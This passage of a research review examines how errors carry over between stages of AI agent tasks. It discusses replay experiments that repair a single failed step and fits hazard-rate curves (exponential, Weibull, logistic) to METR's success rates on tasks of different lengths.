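The researchers also supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested only whether the model could follow it. They distinguish this execution from insight, which includes coming up with plans, and say insight may involve uncertainty that no division into steps removes. If the supplied strategy had been wrong, every call would have followed it and the votes would have agreed on the wrong moves. Similarly, if an agent misunderstood a research question and then divided the project among a thousand assistants, their results could all agree and still be wrong.

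In a preliminary extension, agents also decided by vote how to split multiplication problems and combine the answers. The system solved all its five-digit problems and about 95% of its six-digit ones. This is some evidence that the method doesn't always need a ready-made strategy, but each multiplication problem still has one correct answer.

### Repairing one failure and replaying the rest

The most direct test of inherited errors in research would start from a saved run in which both the design and the analysis failed. The experimenter would restore the agent's files and conversation to the point just after the design stage, replace the faulty design with a correct one, and let the agent continue. *CausalFlow* (2026) sets out the basic requirement for such tests, which is to rerun every later step, because any of them may depend on the one that changed.

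The experimenter should also continue the run several times with the faulty design left in place, because some runs chosen for having failed were merely unlucky and would often do better on a second try without any repair. A third set of continuations would give the corrected design to a new agent with no memory of the failed run. The invented figures below show how the analysis pass rate could distinguish three explanations.

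| How the run continues | Inherited error | Misunderstanding that stays with the agent | Task too hard for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty design, same agent | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Corrected design, same agent | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Corrected design, new agent | 60% | 60% | 20% |

Like any supplied input, a corrected design may also clear up a misreading of the goal. Making the smallest possible correction reduces this problem but may not remove it.

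Researchers have run parts of this experiment on other kinds of work. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used simulated office tasks, such as calculating refunds and applying a product recall. It started with 62 runs, averaging 66 steps each, in which an agent had failed repeatedly. Thirteen models read the failed runs, and each could replace one action in each run. The original agent then continued from that point five times with the replacement and five times with its own original action.

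The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points over continuations with the original action. This baseline was necessary because agents succeeded in 28% of continuations from a randomly chosen step even with no change. Of the 62 runs, 5 were not repaired by any model. In some of the others, the agent had failed to open an attachment with essential information, and a single instruction to open it often fixed the run.

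In about half of these failures, therefore, the agent could do the remaining work once one action was corrected. This fits inherited errors better than a weakness that ruins every step. But the models usually chose an action late in the run, on average about 80% of the way through for one of them, which left few later steps to test. Canale and Soulis also scored only the final result, so their data don't show which later steps improved. The runs that weren't repaired could have had several unrelated mistakes, a shared cause or a mistake that no model found.

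In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) got more mixed results from multi-agent systems. They looked for local mistakes that had not obviously decided the outcome, had Gemini 3.1 Pro correct one mistake at a time, and compared each result with a replay that left the mistake in place.

| System and tasks | Failed runs that succeeded after an unchanged replay | After a repair |
|---|---|---|
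| MetaGPT, multiple-choice questions | 1.0% | 47.2% |
| MathChat, multiple-choice questions | 1.0% | 42.0% |
| ChatDev, multiple-choice questions | 8.0% | 35.8% |
| MathChat, olympiad problems | 28.0% | 51.0% |
| MathChat, school mathematics | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| Magentic-One, general assistant tasks | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| MrlX, web research | 9.5% | 5.8% |

The repair clearly helped in the first four rows, by 23 to 46 points. In the other three, the confidence intervals for the difference include zero. Correcting one mistake may be less useful in the web research tasks, which are among those three and are the closest to a research project. A long search could contain several mistakes that each prevent success, or the agent could keep making new ones for the same reason.

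Replays of the web tasks were also very noisy. When Huang and colleagues replayed successful runs of the last two systems without changing anything, only 37% and 40% succeeded again. With so much variation, a test on 50 failed runs per system could easily miss a moderate benefit. The large gains on multiple-choice questions may be partly due to the corrections themselves, since fixing a step in a short problem can nearly give away the answer.

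*Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) reports a similar comparison on 55 search tasks. Agents continued from the same point with either their original excerpts from the retrieved documents or corrected ones. They succeeded on 74.5% of the tasks with the original excerpts and 83.6% with the corrected ones, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero (−1.8 to 20.0 points). When the original excerpts had left out the needed information completely, correcting them also cut the average number of searches from 11.1 to 2.8 in one group of tasks and from 10.2 to 5.6 in another. An inherited error can thus use up time and money even if the agent eventually recovers.

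The opposite experiment, inserting a mistake, shows when later stages can recover. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026), adding a reviewing agent that could not consult the original source did not improve accuracy. A reviewer with access to the source restored accuracy to between 96% and 98% of what the same pipeline achieved without the mistake. In research, an agent that keeps the raw data could probably recover from a faulty summary in the same way, but not from a failure to take a measurement.

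None of these replay studies scored the design, execution and analysis of a research project separately after a repair. The neuroscience study comes closest, because its evaluators replaced the earlier results of a research pipeline, but they tested only one pipeline and looked mainly at the final stage. The full experiment would take a lot of compute, since each saved run needs several continuations and some would repeat long training runs. A smaller version could use projects with short experiments, repair only the design, and check whether the code and analysis still fail.

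## What success rates on longer tasks show

Evaluators can also look for dependence without scoring each stage, by comparing how often an agent completes short and long tasks. If every hour of work carried the same, independent risk of failure, an agent that completed 80% of one-hour tasks would complete 64% of two-hour tasks (0.8²) and 41% of four-hour tasks (0.8⁴). Its success rate would fall exponentially with task length. If an agent does better than this on long tasks, its failures may be positively correlated across hours, although long tasks also differ from short ones in other ways.

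Most of the data come from METR, which has given agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR defines the length of a task as the time a human expert needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts a 50% success rate.

### A constant risk per hour

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next small stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If it is λ per hour at every point, the chance of completing a task of length t is

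S(t) = e^(−λt) = 0.5^(t/h)

Here h = ln 2 / λ is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. Radioactive decay follows the same pattern, because an atom's chance of decaying in the next minute doesn't depend on how long it has lasted.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first results, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. If its hazard rate were constant, it would complete about 24% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. It would reach 80% success on 19-minute tasks, whereas METR estimated 15 minutes. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise in the data. For six agents, the exponential curve implied by a constant hazard rate fitted about as well overall as METR's curve, with one adjustable number instead of two.

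Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can end the run, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than the model predicts. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, from which the model predicts 6% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time at that length.

Even if success rates fell perfectly exponentially with task length, that would not prove that runs fail at random. Suppose each extra hour of a task carries the same chance of requiring something the agent can never do. Success rates would fall exponentially with length, but the agent would get the same result every time it attempted a given task, so retries would not help.

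### A falling risk

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machine parts fail:

S(t) = e^(−(t/c)^k)

The number c sets the time scale and k sets the shape. If k is 1, the curve is exponential. If k is above 1, the hazard rate rises with length, as it does for a part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls. At k = 0.6, for example, it drops by 24% each time the length doubles.

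Hamilton's estimate of k was significantly below 1 for every model. In February, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. These estimates persuaded Ord more than the better fit did, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Ord reads the values as clustering around 0.6, although the estimates for leading models run up to about 0.9. The value for humans is 0.37.

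METR itself uses a logistic curve:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The slope β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The two horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet imply a slope of about 1. The table compares the curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Logistic, slope 1 | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Weibull, k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 92% | 89% | 82% | 73% |
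| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 11% | 9% | 22% |

The logistic curve with a slope of 1 also has a falling hazard rate, so the general pattern doesn't depend on Hamilton's choice of curve. Ord reports that the logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull. In March, METR (2026) compared how well about a dozen curves predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models did best, with the Weibull and several others close behind.

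The choice of curve matters greatly at high reliability. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is one twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve, and that the data aren't enough to determine which curve is right.

### Whether agents get safer as they go

A falling hazard rate may mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, perhaps because it has learned its way around the project's files. It can also result from a mix of easier and harder tasks, even if the risk on each task stays constant. For example, if half of the tasks have a constant rate of 0.1 failures per hour and the other half a constant rate of 1 per hour, the overall hazard rate starts at 0.55 per hour and falls toward 0.1 as runs on the harder tasks fail and mostly easier ones remain.

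| Task length | Low-risk tasks | High-risk tasks | All tasks | Constant hazard, from the one-hour rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 37% | 64% | 64% |
| 4 hours | 67% | 2% | 34% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 45% | 0.03% | 22% | 3% |

The average hazard rate starts at 0.55 per hour and falls to 0.12 by the fourth hour. By then, most runs on high-risk tasks have failed, and 97% of the remaining runs are on low-risk tasks. A Weibull curve through the one-hour and four-hour rates has a shape parameter k of 0.62, almost the same as the value Ord gets from METR's data.

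The same selection effect makes conditional success rates rise from stage to stage when tasks vary in difficulty. Frank Proschan used it in 1963 to explain why the failure rate of aircraft air-conditioning systems seemed to fall with time, and James Vaupel and Anatoli Yashin described its effects on human populations in 1985. Ord had raised it in a footnote to the 2025 paper, noting that some tasks may be easier than others per unit of time.

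Collecting more success rates at more lengths can't remove the ambiguity, because every Weibull curve with k below 1 is an average of exponential curves with different hazard rates. The logistic curve with a slope of 1 is also such an average when the tasks' hazard rates follow an exponential distribution. The hazard rates could also differ between runs instead of tasks. An agent that misread the goal in only some runs would produce the same kind of curve, and the misreading would be a shared cause in the sense used for stages.

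An agent with a 50% success rate might have even odds on every task, or it might reliably succeed on some tasks and reliably fail on others. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish these cases. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a GPT-5 agent attempted tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its 50% horizon. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an even chance of success, six runs of a task would all end the same way only about 3% of the time.

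The pattern holds for other models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. In 83% of model-task pairs, every run had the same result. If success depended only on the model and task length, the figure would be about 60%. Tasks of equal length therefore differ greatly in how hard they are for a given model, as the mixture explanation requires. This doesn't prove that the hazard rate is constant within each task, because agents might also become less likely to fail as they work.

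Researchers disagree about how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, refitted the data with a separate difficulty for each task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on tasks drawn at random. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar statistical model had given 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's published ones for recent models. The results probably differed because Moss had treated errors in the estimated human completion times as differences in difficulty.

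The shape of the curve has barely changed as models have improved, which is weaker evidence that it comes from the mixture of tasks. Ord finds little trend in k, and METR's single shared slope predicted better than a separate slope for each model. Every model attempts the same tasks, so a mixture of tasks would give them all a similar curve. If the shape came from agents learning during a run, stronger models would probably have a different one. However, METR attributes the shared slope's advantage to noise in estimating separate slopes, and that noise could hide real differences between models.

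Humans had a lower k on METR's tasks, which might mean they are better at correcting their own mistakes. But the human results pool people of different ability, and Ord points out that pooling would flatten their curve even if each person had a constant hazard rate.

In METR's first results, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days, so the curve seems to have stretched toward longer tasks without changing shape. In the web version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Ord infers that the hazard rate at every task length halved in each doubling period, whatever the curve's shape. That is true only if the hazard rate is the same at every length. For a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, doubling every horizon lowers the hazard rate at each length by only about a third.

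### Errors in the data that look like dependence

Errors in recorded task lengths also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR uses an expert's estimate instead of a measured time for 29% of the tasks, and these estimates are noisier.

The effect can be large. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate and a half-life of one hour, and that at every recorded length, half of the tasks really take half as long and the others take twice as long. The agent would pass 48% of tasks recorded at one hour and 13% of those recorded at four hours. Extrapolating from the 48% with a constant hazard rate would predict 5% at four hours. A Weibull curve through the two pass rates has a k of 0.74, although the agent's true k is 1.

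METR tried to remove this noise from Claude Opus 4.6's results, which lowered the model's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and slightly raised its 80% horizon. The corrected curve is steeper, so some of the apparent fall in the hazard rate probably came from noise in the timings. METR stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

Failures on very short tasks also have a surprisingly large effect on horizon estimates. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. Even occasional failures on trivial tasks make the fitted logistic curve shallower everywhere.

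Some of those failures may have nothing to do with length. Suppose an agent misreads the instructions in 5% of runs, regardless of task length, and otherwise fails at a constant rate of 0.1 per hour. It would complete about 94% of six-minute tasks, which implies a hazard rate of about 0.6 per hour if the misreadings aren't separated out. Comparing success rates on one-hour and two-hour tasks would give the true rate of 0.1. The falling hazard rate here reflects real dependence, because the risk of misreading the instructions arises only once per run, however long the run is. A broken task or an unfair scoring program would produce the same figures.

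### What the length of a task measures

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. Tasks that take a person longer often contain harder problems as well as more of them. The hazard rate should rise with length if the work gets harder per hour, which could hide positive dependence between the hours, and should fall if long tasks contain more routine work.

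Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty for AI rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises at all. An agent that passes half of the two-minute tasks will therefore pass almost half of the 30-minute ones, whereas with a constant hazard rate it would pass about one in 33,000. The 30-minute tasks in the collection are not much harder than the two-minute ones, so this result is not evidence that the agent's hazard rate falls to nearly zero after two minutes.

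An agent's chance of completing a task of a given length also depends on the kind of work. In a January note, METR (2026) reports that time horizons are similar for software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to use a computer by looking at the screen. A research project that combines programming with reading plots could therefore have parts with very different risks of failure.

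METR also chooses tasks that are hard to split into independent pieces. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. A 16-hour task in its collection is therefore not two 8-hour tasks in a row, and the success rate on 16-hour tasks need not equal the square of the rate on 8-hour tasks. The chains of subtasks built by Wan and colleagues come closer to a direct test.

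Most importantly, METR's data include only a final result for each run, with no separate scores for design, coding or analysis. A failure on an eight-hour task could have begun with a wrong assumption in the first minute. The hazard rate in these models comes from comparing different tasks, so unlike the step labels that Rahman and colleagues collected, it doesn't show when runs went wrong.

### Newer measurements

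Until recently, METR had no task longer than 30 hours, and it called estimates above 16 hours unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

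A doubling time describes how the curve moves from one model to the next but not the curve's shape, so the faster growth isn't evidence for or against a falling hazard rate. The open-ended tasks are more informative. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models can do a week of checkable work and still fail at a task that depends on judgment, which is further evidence that risk depends on the kind of work as well as its length.

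In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) refitted the results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplied every task length by the same factor would leave k unchanged, but a proportionally larger error on longer tasks would alter it. One likely source of such an error is the use of more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test for.

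Nguyen and Fithian's October refit is the most thorough of the newer ones. Its curves predicted held-out results better than a logistic curve did, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, all the curves were nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between time and difficulty that holds up to 30 hours may not hold for longer tasks.

These results support the finding that success rates fall more slowly with task length than a constant hazard rate predicts. They also strengthen the case that differences between tasks cause much of the effect. None of them shows that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a run goes on.

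### Using the curve in a forecast

The shape of the curve determines how wrong a multiplicative prediction would be. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and a forecaster divides a 40-hour project into five eight-hour stages. The forecaster then predicts the agent's chance of completing the project by raising its success rate on separate eight-hour tasks to the fifth power.

| Curve | Success on an eight-hour task | Forecast for five stages | Success on a 40-hour task |
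|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 87% | 50% | 50% |
| Logistic, slope 1 | 83% | 40% | 50% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 77% | 27% | 50% |

With the Weibull curve, the forecast is only about half the true rate. This comparison assumes that the shape fitted to older models still holds at 40 hours and that the separate tasks resemble the stages of the project.

The right correction depends on what causes the curve. If it is caused by differences between tasks, a forecaster who knows what kind of project is coming can multiply the success rates from similar tasks. If it is caused by runs that go wrong from the start, multiplying will give too low an estimate even for a single familiar project, and the forecaster would need repeated runs of that project to find out how much too low.
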